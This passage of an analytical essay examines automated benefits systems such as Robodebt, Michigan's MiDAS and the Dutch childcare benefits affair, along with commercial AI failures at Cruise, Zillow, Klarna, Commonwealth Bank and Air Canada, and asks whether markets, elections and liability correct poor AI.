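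The problem disappears in the model if users can judge the service and choose between suppliers, because a contractor then has to charge less for worse quality. Benefit claimants can't choose their supplier. Hart and colleagues note that a government can replace a bad contractor, but it has to notice the problem first, and an unmotivated politician may write a bad contract and never supervise it.

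A contract for benefits software can easily specify a price, a launch date and how quickly claims must be processed. Requiring that fraud accusations be correct is much harder, because checking one takes an investigation, and agencies often buy the software to avoid that expense. FAST (2021), a company that sells tax and benefits software to governments, advertises its reputation for delivering "on time and on budget". Some agencies try to include quality in the contract. Medicare, for example, adjusts its WISeR contractors' pay for successful appeals.

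The basic model also assumes that the government cares about everyone the service affects. An agency under pressure to save money may ignore the harm to claimants just as a contractor would. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, write that underfunded American agencies turned to automation largely to contain costs, and that wrong rules usually got into the software through mistakes or inattention. Deliberate cost-cutting by a vendor explains only some of the failures in the cases below, and none where the agency ran the system itself.

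### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services proposed it, and the government adopted it in the 2015 budget. The department compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for a longer period, often a full year. The software spread that total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

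Suppose a student claims benefits for the first half of the year and correctly reports earning nothing. In the second half, the student stops claiming and takes a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400.

| Per fortnight | First half, on benefits | Second half, at work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
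| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the student was due | A$500 | Not claiming |
| Benefit due according to the average | A$200 | Not claiming |

The software calculates that the department overpaid the student by A$300 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$3,900, although the student owes nothing.

Averaging can also miss real debts. If someone earns A$800 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, and reports neither, they owe A$200. Their average of A$400 a fortnight is within the limit, so the software finds no debt. The method only works for people with steady earnings. According to an article in Austaxpolicy, this excludes many people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic and tax years don't match.

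The department asked people to correct the figures, which could mean finding payslips from five years earlier. If they didn't reply, it usually used the average. Staff had previously done more of this checking themselves, often by asking employers for pay records.

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found in its July 2023 report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The commission wrote that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices,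 according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The earliest warning came in 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that using averages this way did not fit the law. Andrew Wilkie, a Member of Parliament, says in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023) that he raised the alarm in 2016 publicly, with ministers and with the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who warned about the use of averages in 2017, told the ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

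People who appealed to a tribunal often won, and several decisions rejected averaging outright. But each decision settled only the case in front of the tribunal. The department didn't appeal to a higher level, where it could have lost more publicly, and it kept sending the same letters to everyone else.

A court case led the government to end the scheme. In November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court was due to hear a challenge by Deanna Amato, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages. The scheme had run for nearly five years after the lawyers' advice and for about three years after public criticism became heavy.

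Taxpayers paid for the mistake. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund about A$720 million, cancel demands for about A$400 million and pay A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 per person affected. SBS reported that the Royal Commission advised against a special compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and recommended higher benefits instead. But the commission's evidence helped the victims reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

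The department designed and ran the scheme itself, so no vendor had a contract to lose. It paid the consultancy PwC to review the scheme in 2017, but PwC never delivered a final report.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a very similar mistake with software it bought. The 2008 recession had pushed the state's unemployment rate above 15%, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The state's auditor had criticized the agency for missing overpayments and fraud, at an estimated cost of $260 million (Michigan Public, 2011). The agency wanted to automate as much as possible and hired FAST and two other companies to help. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost about $47 million and began handling claims in October 2013.

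The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals ruling that took the claimants' allegations as true, describes how MiDAS found fraud:

1. The software compared a claimant's reports with records from employers and government agencies.
2. If someone had earned money during a three-month quarter but reported no income for some week in it, the software treated this as fraud.
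3. It sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer used. A missing reply counted as fraud, and so did certain answers.
4. It ended the person's right to benefits and added a penalty. Anyone who didn't object within 30 days lost the right to appeal.

Suppose a worker earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and honestly claims $300 a week in benefits for the other seven. The $6,000 averages about $460 a week over all 13 weeks, so the worker seems to have hidden income. Michigan's penalty was 400% of the benefits, then the highest in the country. The worker would owe the $2,100 in benefits plus $8,400, or $10,500 before interest.

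The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later checked the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. An early review of about 22,000 of them found that 93% were wrong. The full results are in the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
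| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

About 70% of all 62,784 findings were wrong, though people often quote the 93% figure as if it covered the whole system. These numbers are still much better evidence than the reversal rates in health insurance, because the agency reviewed cases that people hadn't appealed. The state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the other 92% as an error rate, but it is a reversal rate.

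According to the agency, in most of the reversed fraud cases the claimant had received too much money but hadn't meant to cheat. Those people should have repaid the benefits without a penalty.

Fraud determinations had roughly half the error rate when an investigator was involved, although investigators may have received different kinds of cases. Investigators still got nearly half of their cases wrong, mainly because they followed the same rule as the software. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

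The errors could bring the state a lot of money. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $1,000 claim saves $1,000, but Michigan could bill a claimant $5,000 over $1,000 of benefits. *Automated Stategraft*, a critical account by Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, reports that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. Not all of that came from false findings, and the agency often failed to collect. In 2017 it said it was refunding $20.8 million.

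Lawyers for the unemployed noticed the problem first. Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic, saw fraud cases jump around the time MiDAS started. The Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, sued in April 2015. The agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases by itself that August, about four months after the lawsuit and 22 months after the launch. Officials were still defending the system that month as a way to save money. Kohl quotes the vendor as recalling that people from the state said, "I guess maybe you should turn it off now," once the story was big enough in the newspapers.

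Getting money back took much longer. In the federal case, the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims, because no earlier case had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. By then a lower court had refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, and only four people's claims were left. A separate class action in the state courts settled for $20 million. It received final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic findings, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people accused. Kohl adds that the agency was still taking money from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline.

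### What happened to the vendor

FAST argued in court that it had only supplied software. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan decided that the company could be sued as though it were part of the state, because its employees worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and helped design the system. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST had helped write the questionnaires. According to some testimony, the agency alone set the rules, and FAST claimed that the agency had treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud before the company arrived. If FAST was right, the software applied an old bad rule to far more people. The claims against FAST and another contractor, CSG, were still pending in June 2023.

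FAST kept winning contracts. According to its client list, it began work on Washington State's unemployment benefits in May 2015, a month after the Sugar Law Center sued, and on Illinois's unemployment taxes in July 2016. Tennessee hired it in September 2022 after watching demonstrations and consulting other states' unemployment programs. Vermont was negotiating with it in 2023.

The choice seems to have worked out for Tennessee. The Tennessee Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Automation in Action* (2025) reports that the weekly form took claimants 7.3 minutes instead of 15, and that the department paid about 1,000 more first-time claims a month. In late 2024 the department met the federal quality standards for eligibility decisions for the first time since 2008. The document is an award entry and doesn't give an error rate for fraud findings. But the results suggest that other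 states may have had good reasons to keep buying from FAST, and that much of the damage in Michigan came from the state agency's rules.

In April 2023, Michigan signed a contract with the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS, at a projected cost of more than $78 million over ten years. Deloitte was supposed to finish in 2025, but the part for employers' taxes went live in February 2026, and the agency scheduled the part for benefits for later that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* (2026). So even the state, which was paying for MiDAS, needed more than 12 years to change suppliers. During that time, MiDAS also made mistakes in claimants' favor. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that the agency paid over $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October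 2022.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. From 2013 until 2019 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials doing the checks weren't told why an application had scored high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax office's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

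A high score only led to a check, but the recovery rule made checks disastrous for families without perfect records. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents can prove they paid €1,900 of their €2,000 share. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by about €83. The tax office interpreted the law as denying the whole benefit to parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share, so it would have demanded all €10,000 back. It also refused payment plans to many parents whom it suspected of acting deliberately.

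The unequal checks and the full repayments made each other worse. Suppose one in five families has a small gap in its paperwork, regardless of nationality. If the tax office checks 10% of Dutch families and 30% of the others, then 2% of the Dutch families and 6% of the others have to repay all their benefits.

Early estimates put the number of families affected at about 26,000, and the government has since recognized many more. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. In spring 2017, a lawyer inside the tax office warned that it had acted wrongly towards parents who used one childminding agency, and in August the National Ombudsman criticized its treatment of them. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, kept upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept drawing attention to the issue in the meantime. A parliamentary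 committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021.

The state has promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognizes as a victim, and the total cost runs to billions of euros. The data protection authority also fined the tax office €2.75 million, but this only transferred money within the state. As in Australia, the agency ran the system itself, so there was no vendor to punish.

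### Simple rules and learned models

Robodebt averaged people's annual income over 26 fortnights, and MiDAS followed chains of yes-or-no questions. Neither was AI in the usual sense. The Dutch score came from a learned model, but one much simpler than today's language models, and a legal rule written by people caused most of the harm. These cases therefore can't show how often modern AI would make mistakes in benefit decisions.

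These cases show how hard it is to stop a bad system even when its fault is simple. A lawyer can quickly explain income averaging to a judge, and a few payslips can prove it wrong. Because the same rule produced most of the false debts, one court challenge could end them all. A learned model may give thousands of people wrong answers for slightly different reasons. Each person would have to show what went wrong in their own case, and a common fault would be harder to prove. Finding one would probably take an audit of a random sample, like Michigan's review, and the agency decides whether to do one.

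A model trained on an agency's past decisions can also learn its mistakes. If Michigan had trained one on its fraud findings from 2013 to 2015, most of the cases labeled fraud would have been labeled wrongly, and the model would have scored as most accurate by reproducing the false accusations.

Better AI could still prevent the errors in these cases. Australia used averages because getting fortnightly pay records took staff time. Software that could read payslips and write to employers would make it easy to use the real figures. But an agency that profits from false debts has little reason to buy it.

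### Deloitte's eligibility systems

Michigan chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS. Deloitte is also the largest supplier of software that helps states decide who qualifies for Medicaid, and often for food aid. KFF Health News reported in 2024 that 25 states used Deloitte's systems under contracts worth at least $6 billion.

Tennessee began using its Deloitte system statewide in 2019. In March 2020, families who had lost coverage sued the state. After a trial, a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Tennessee's Medicaid program had violated Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional right to due process. He found that it had wrongly cut people off, failed to consider every category under which they might qualify, and denied some of them fair hearings. He wrote that people entitled to coverage should not need luck, perseverance and zealous lawyers to get it.

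Deloitte was not a defendant. The company says that states own the systems and set the rules, which is largely true. But this arrangement lets the state and the vendor blame each other, much as SafeRent tried to blame landlords. In January 2024, three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Deloitte over errors in its Texas system, alleging that it had misled its customers.

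When benefits systems have errors, the state often has to pay the vendor to change the software. If the contract treats a repair as new work, the vendor may earn extra revenue from a mistake, depending on who caused it. Hart and colleagues' model suggests that a vendor will do a poor job of whatever the contract doesn't cover.

Medicaid's funding also gives states less reason to make sure a system is worth its price. The federal government usually pays 90% of the cost of building an eligibility system and 75% of the cost of running it, so a state typically pays $10 million to build a $100 million system.

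Michigan still signed its unemployment insurance contract with Deloitte three years after the Tennessee families sued, and Deloitte was delivering the new system in 2026. The contract predates the Tennessee ruling, so it doesn't show how buyers reacted to the ruling. States will need more software work because a federal law passed in 2025 requires them to check, from January 2027, whether many adults on Medicaid are working. A state with a month or a year to change its software will normally turn to the company that already maintains it.

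### Elections and budgets

Agencies answer to politicians, who answer to voters, so elections could put pressure on agencies as customers do on firms. They have had some effect. In Michigan, pressure from lawmakers helped bring about the review, the legislature cut the 400% penalty to 100%, and Steve Gray, the critic from the legal clinic, later ran the agency for a while. Australia's Labor Party promised a Royal Commission before it won the 2022 election, and then held one.

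None of the three systems ended because of an election. Australia's government won reelection in May 2019 while Robodebt was running, and dropped the scheme six months later because of a court case. The Dutch prime minister's party won the most seats in March 2021, two months after his government resigned over the childcare affair, and he stayed in office. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, called the agency's conduct an "egregious act" during her 2018 campaign. After she won, her office fought the victims up to the state's supreme court and lost (Michigan Public, 2022). An attorney general normally has to defend the state, but voters who believed her campaign might have expected otherwise. Wrongly accused claimants are a small minority, and other voters have many other issues to consider.

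Budgets seem to push agencies mainly toward catching overpayments. In 2011, Michigan's auditor measured missed fraud when no one was measuring false accusations, and the agency responded with MiDAS, a system that found fraud almost everywhere. When the agency had to compensate victims, the legislature appropriated the $20 million separately (SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022)). But audits can also expose harm to claimants. In February 2016, the same auditor's office criticized MiDAS for demanding repayment of benefits that the system itself had approved.

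### Whether people did it better

Defenders of automation can reasonably reply that human officials also make many mistakes. In Michigan, judges changed or overturned 41% of all the agency's decisions that reached them in the year to September 2016, after staff had taken back the fraud cases. But a reversal doesn't always mean that staff made a mistake, because claimants often brought new facts to the hearing. The investigators' 44% is an error rate, but the software picked the cases and the agency's rules told the investigators how to read them. Tennessee's staff and their old software had failed the federal quality standards for over a decade. In the Dutch affair, people made the final decisions and judges upheld them.

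None of these systems has a human baseline from before automation. Nobody checked a sample of the fraud findings that Michigan's staff made in 2012 in the same way as the findings from 2014. The staff may therefore have been wrong just as often, though this is unlikely given an error rate of 85%.

The software clearly increased the number of decisions. Michigan's agency made nearly 27,000 fraud findings in 2014, about twice as many as in 2012, according to a memo by Gray quoted in News Sniffer's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*. Australia's department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 letters a week. An official who spends an hour on each file can wrongly accuse only a limited number of people, and colleagues may soon notice the pattern. Faster accusations also slowed the appeals system, the claimants' main protection. Michigan's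 administrative courts fell 23,000 cases behind, so many people with a good case had to wait, while the agency could keep taking money from others who had missed the deadline.

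## Cases in which poor AI did cost the firm

The benefit claimants whom software wrongly accused of fraud could not take their claims elsewhere. Firms that sell to the public, however, can lose customers, and some AI errors cost a firm money even when its customers stay. Several companies have stopped or scaled back AI that performed badly, and their cases are the best evidence that competition can work as economists expect.

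### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor support their case for trusting the market by comparing four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, expanded cautiously, published a lot about its safety and had the best safety results. Cruise, a General Motors company, expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as testers. By 2025 Waymo led the market, Cruise was closing and Uber had sold its unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought it too early to say how much its approach would hurt the company. They believe that safety helped cause these differences in commercial success.

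Waymo has continued to grow, expanding its commercial driverless service to 13 metropolitan areas in September 2026 (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles of Waymo driving, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

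Tesla's position is still unclear. Its driverless Cybercab taxis had eight crashes in the two months after their launch in Austin, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* (Webtekno) adds that four of them were in driverless service at no more than about 5 miles per hour, and that both crashes with injuries were in high-speed tests with a driver on board. Without the number of miles driven, we can't tell from these crashes whether the cars are worse than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues from federal data that crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance software and its robotaxis have risen faster than miles driven. Part of the rise in driver-assistance crashes may come from more city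 driving, which is harder than highway driving and grew from 36% to 42% of the miles. Tesla says its software has far fewer major collisions than people do.

Customers had little to do with Cruise's decline. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. There is little sign that riders had been leaving before the suspension. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation played a "small but helpful role" in the industry, but that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its license.

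Uber's case is similar. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the governor suspended its tests there within days, and Uber sold the unit in December 2020. Uber had no regular driverless service that customers could abandon. Both victims were pedestrians, so the harm was an externality. Customers had no reason to respond to it, and the state intervened. Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of safety from that of other factors. Waymo, for example, began early and has a rich owner, and good engineering could produce both fewer crashes and a better taxi service.

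Passengers would struggle to punish an unsafe company by themselves because they rarely see a crash. Hubbard puts the average Waymo ride in California at 4.25 miles. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, that means one crash in about 184,000 rides, compared with one in about 58,000 at the human rate. Someone who rode every day for 50 years would take about 18,000 rides and probably never notice the difference. Passengers learn which company is safer from the news and from crash data that regulators require companies to file.

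Riders do seem to react to things they can see. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026, and by Hubbard's calculation its California rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level. Freeway service began to return at the end of July, and rides rose by about 24% in September. Summer demand may have been weak for other reasons, but passengers notice a slower trip more easily than a slightly higher risk of a crash.

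### Social media feeds

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the market didn't reward safety in social media. The algorithms that choose what people see in their feeds are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social problems. TikTok's success put pressure on its competitors to fill their feeds with more recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main difference from cars is that people can easily trace a crash to a product, which damages the company's reputation at once. The harm from a feed is extremely hard to trace, and researchers still disagree about it. People have also had more than a century to work out what to expect of safe transport. In the early decades of cars, safety wasn't considered the manufacturer's responsibility.

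Suppose a 14-year-old sleeps badly and her grades fall. Her parents might blame the app, her friends, her school or the phone itself, and they couldn't easily show that she would have slept better if the app had ranked its videos differently. Each extra hour she watches brings the company more advertising revenue. In the profit formula, the company's gain from the error, *g*, is positive, and the chance of tracing the error, *c*, is close to zero. The advertisers who pay for the service also gain from her extra hour. Feeds are only loosely a case of less capable AI, though, because there is no human baseline. Staff never chose posts individually for a billion people.

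### Zillow's home-buying software

Zillow, an American property website, lost money directly through its own errors. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes, made light repairs and resold them. Software helped it predict what a home would sell for a few months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public reported.

On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying service and cutting about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. In three months the home business had lost $422 million before tax, more than three times what the website and its advertising earned.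 According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), news had come out only the day before that Zillow was offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion.

Owners whom Zillow overpaid had no reason to complain, and owners could turn down offers that were too low, which made the software's mistakes more expensive for Zillow. Suppose every home is worth $400,000, and the software's estimate is $20,000 too high half the time and $20,000 too low the other half. The estimates are right on average, but if owners know roughly what their homes are worth, they accept only the high offers, and Zillow overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. This is Akerlof's problem again, with Zillow as the buyer who knows less than the seller. A patient can't turn down an insurer's prediction when it is too low.

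It is uncertain how much of the loss the software caused. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The company also said that a large enough business would need too much capital and make its earnings too volatile, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. The home business had already lost $254 million in the first nine months of 2020. Zillow published no comparison with human appraisers, who might have predicted prices just as badly during the pandemic. The case shows a firm responding quickly to errors that cost it money, but it doesn't show that people would have made fewer errors.

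### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced an AI customer service assistant in early 2024. OpenAI, which supplied the model, reports in its promotional account *Klarna* that the assistant handled two thirds of the company's customer service chats in its first month, as much work as 700 full-time agents. It also reports that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and that 25% fewer came back with the same problem. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, which led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person.

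Klarna's return to human agents was much smaller than it sounds. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the new scheme then had two freelance agents and that a spokesperson called Klarna "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski hoped the new recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outside firms (PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*), so the plan was mainly to exchange one group of people for another. The AI assistant's workload kept growing. It reached the equivalent of 800 agents that same month, according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, and 853 by November.

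It isn't clear that customers forced the change. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained about generic answers and an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna said that satisfaction hadn't dropped. Its active users grew by 32% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, to 114 million. Klarna (2026) reported more than 120 million in the second quarter of 2026, with revenue up 27% on the year before. This growth could hide the loss of some unhappy customers, but any market penalty was too small to see in the results.

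Klarna didn't give up its savings either. Its customer service and operations costs rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later, but fell about 10% per user because it had so many more users. Leggett pointed out that Klarna pushed to cut costs while preparing to go public, which it did in September 2025, and wondered how far it had managed the way its savings looked to investors.

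### Commonwealth Bank's job cuts

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Even by that figure, it was cutting one job for about every nine calls saved per working day.

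The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that staff instead saw calls rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank wouldn't be open about call volumes. On August 21, four days before the next hearing, the bank dropped the cuts. It told Information Age, an Australian technology news site, that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it apologized to the staff. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarizes a report in the Australian Financial Review, says the bank also conceded that workloads had increased.

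The workers and their union forced this reversal. The tribunal gave them a way to press the bank, but the bank gave in before the tribunal ruled on the cuts. Customers contributed only by continuing to phone, and nothing suggests that many moved their accounts in those few weeks. The bank might have found its mistake without the union, since overtime is expensive. The reversal covered only the jobs, and the bank didn't say it would withdraw the bot. Still, the staff saw the queues every day and had an organization that could act on what they saw, which most customers and nearly all rejected applicants lack.

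### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund, and in February 2023 sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada refused to pay the refund, though it said it had offered a $200 coupon.

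In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. Some press reports give the amount as $880, which is what Moffatt had asked for.

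An award this small gives an airline little reason to check its chatbot. Suppose the chatbot misled other passengers in the same way and each overpaid by as much as Moffatt did. Air Canada would gain C$650.88 from each passenger and lose C$812.02 to each one who won a case, so it would come out ahead unless about four in five of them sued and won. This calculation leaves out staff time and bad publicity, and the publicity was probably the larger cost. There is no sign that the airline misled anyone on purpose. It didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the error may have come from simple scripted software.

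Moffatt could prove the error because a chat leaves text that a customer can save. A passenger who got the same wrong answer from an employee over the phone would have had a much weaker case, so a chatbot's errors can be easier to prove than a person's.

### What the corrected cases have in common

Ivanova reports that McDonald's ended a trial of an AI system for taking drive-through orders after three years. The system's mistakes included trying to add bacon to an ice cream and giving one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. The six cases below differ a lot in how long the correction took and who brought it about.

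| Case | Who bore the error | Time to correction | What forced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise | A pedestrian | About 16 months after paid driverless rides began | State regulator |
| Zillow | Zillow | About 3½ years after launch | Its own losses |
| Klarna | Customers | About 15 months after launch | Management, citing quality |
| Commonwealth Bank | Staff and callers | About a month after it announced the cuts | Union, using a tribunal |
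| Air Canada | A passenger | 3 months from the error to admitting it, 15 to the order to pay | Passenger, then a tribunal |
| McDonald's | Customers and restaurants | 3 years after the trial began | The company's own decision |

In each case, someone could see that something had gone wrong and knew which company was responsible. Zillow saw its losses when it compared its homes with current prices, and a customer whose order came to 260 McNuggets could see the mistake and knew who had taken the order. The harm also usually fell on the firm itself or on customers who could go elsewhere. Cruise is the exception, and a regulator had to act. These conditions also held for the Chinese lender that left only small debts to its AI callers.

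Visible errors don't guarantee a quick correction. McDonald's kept its AI ordering system for three years, even though drive-through customers could see mistakes immediately and eat elsewhere the next day. But this was a trial, and a company may reasonably tolerate errors while it finds out whether a system can improve.

None of the six firms is documented to have lost substantial revenue because customers left. Zillow's losses came from the homes it bought, and Cruise lost its permits. But the threat of losing customers can still lead a firm to correct an error early enough to keep them, in which case it loses no revenue. Siemiatkowski described access to a person as critical for Klarna's brand, which suggests that he was thinking of future customers even though the existing ones were staying.

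### Failures and corrections that stay hidden

These cases are public because someone exposed them. Moffatt saved a screenshot, bank staff reported what was happening to their union, and a listed company had to publish its losses. When nobody exposes an error, the firm usually pays nothing, and the case is left out of collections like this one. The known cases therefore make the market look better at punishing poor AI than it is. Rite Aid used its face recognition for nearly eight years, and a similar program at a chain that no reporter investigated could still be running.

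The correction times are biased in the same way. Only corrected systems have an end date, so an average leaves out those still making errors, some of which may have been running longer than any in the table.

Corrections inside firms can be just as hard to see, and leaving them out makes the market look worse than it is. An insurer that tests a new model and drops it because it pays too many fraudulent claims has no reason to tell anyone. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return and 16% had spread across the whole company. Firms presumably dropped or limited many of the others without public scandal, but the survey measures returns to the firm, not accuracy. Nearly two thirds of the executives also said that fear of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the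 value, and that fear may keep some bad projects going.

The missing cases could greatly change the estimated share of firms that correct poor AI. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI that does a job worse than people did. The public hears about 50 of them, and 40 of those correct the problem, a rate of 80%. The true rate is 4% if none of the other 950 firms corrects its system, and 99% if all of them do. Reversal rates in health insurance leave a similarly wide range of possibilities.

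The two biases probably affect different kinds of work. When the firm pays for its errors, as with home prices or overdue loans, most of the hidden cases are likely to be problems it quietly corrected, and the market works better than the scandals suggest. When errors harm rejected tenants or patients who never appeal, most of the hidden cases are likely to be failures that continue. In customer service, either is plausible, since satisfaction scores don't include customers who give up and leave.

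## Liability, appeal rights and other substitutes for customer pressure

A rejected tenant can't respond by taking business elsewhere, but a court can order compensation, a regulator can inspect files, and a buyer can write penalties into a contract. In the profit formula, each of these raises either *c*, the chance that someone traces an error back to the deployer, or *L*, what the deployer then loses. The deterrent is *c* × *L*, so a $1 million fine does little if nobody ever finds the error. Even if many patients use a right of appeal, it does little when an insurer that loses pays only what it already owed.

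### When liability makes a firm careful

The law has two basic ways to make a firm pay for harm. Under strict liability, it pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* why either rule can, in principle, lead a firm to take the right amount of care. His basic case involves injurers and victims who have no contract with each other, such as drivers and pedestrians. A screening company and the applicants it reports on are in the same position.

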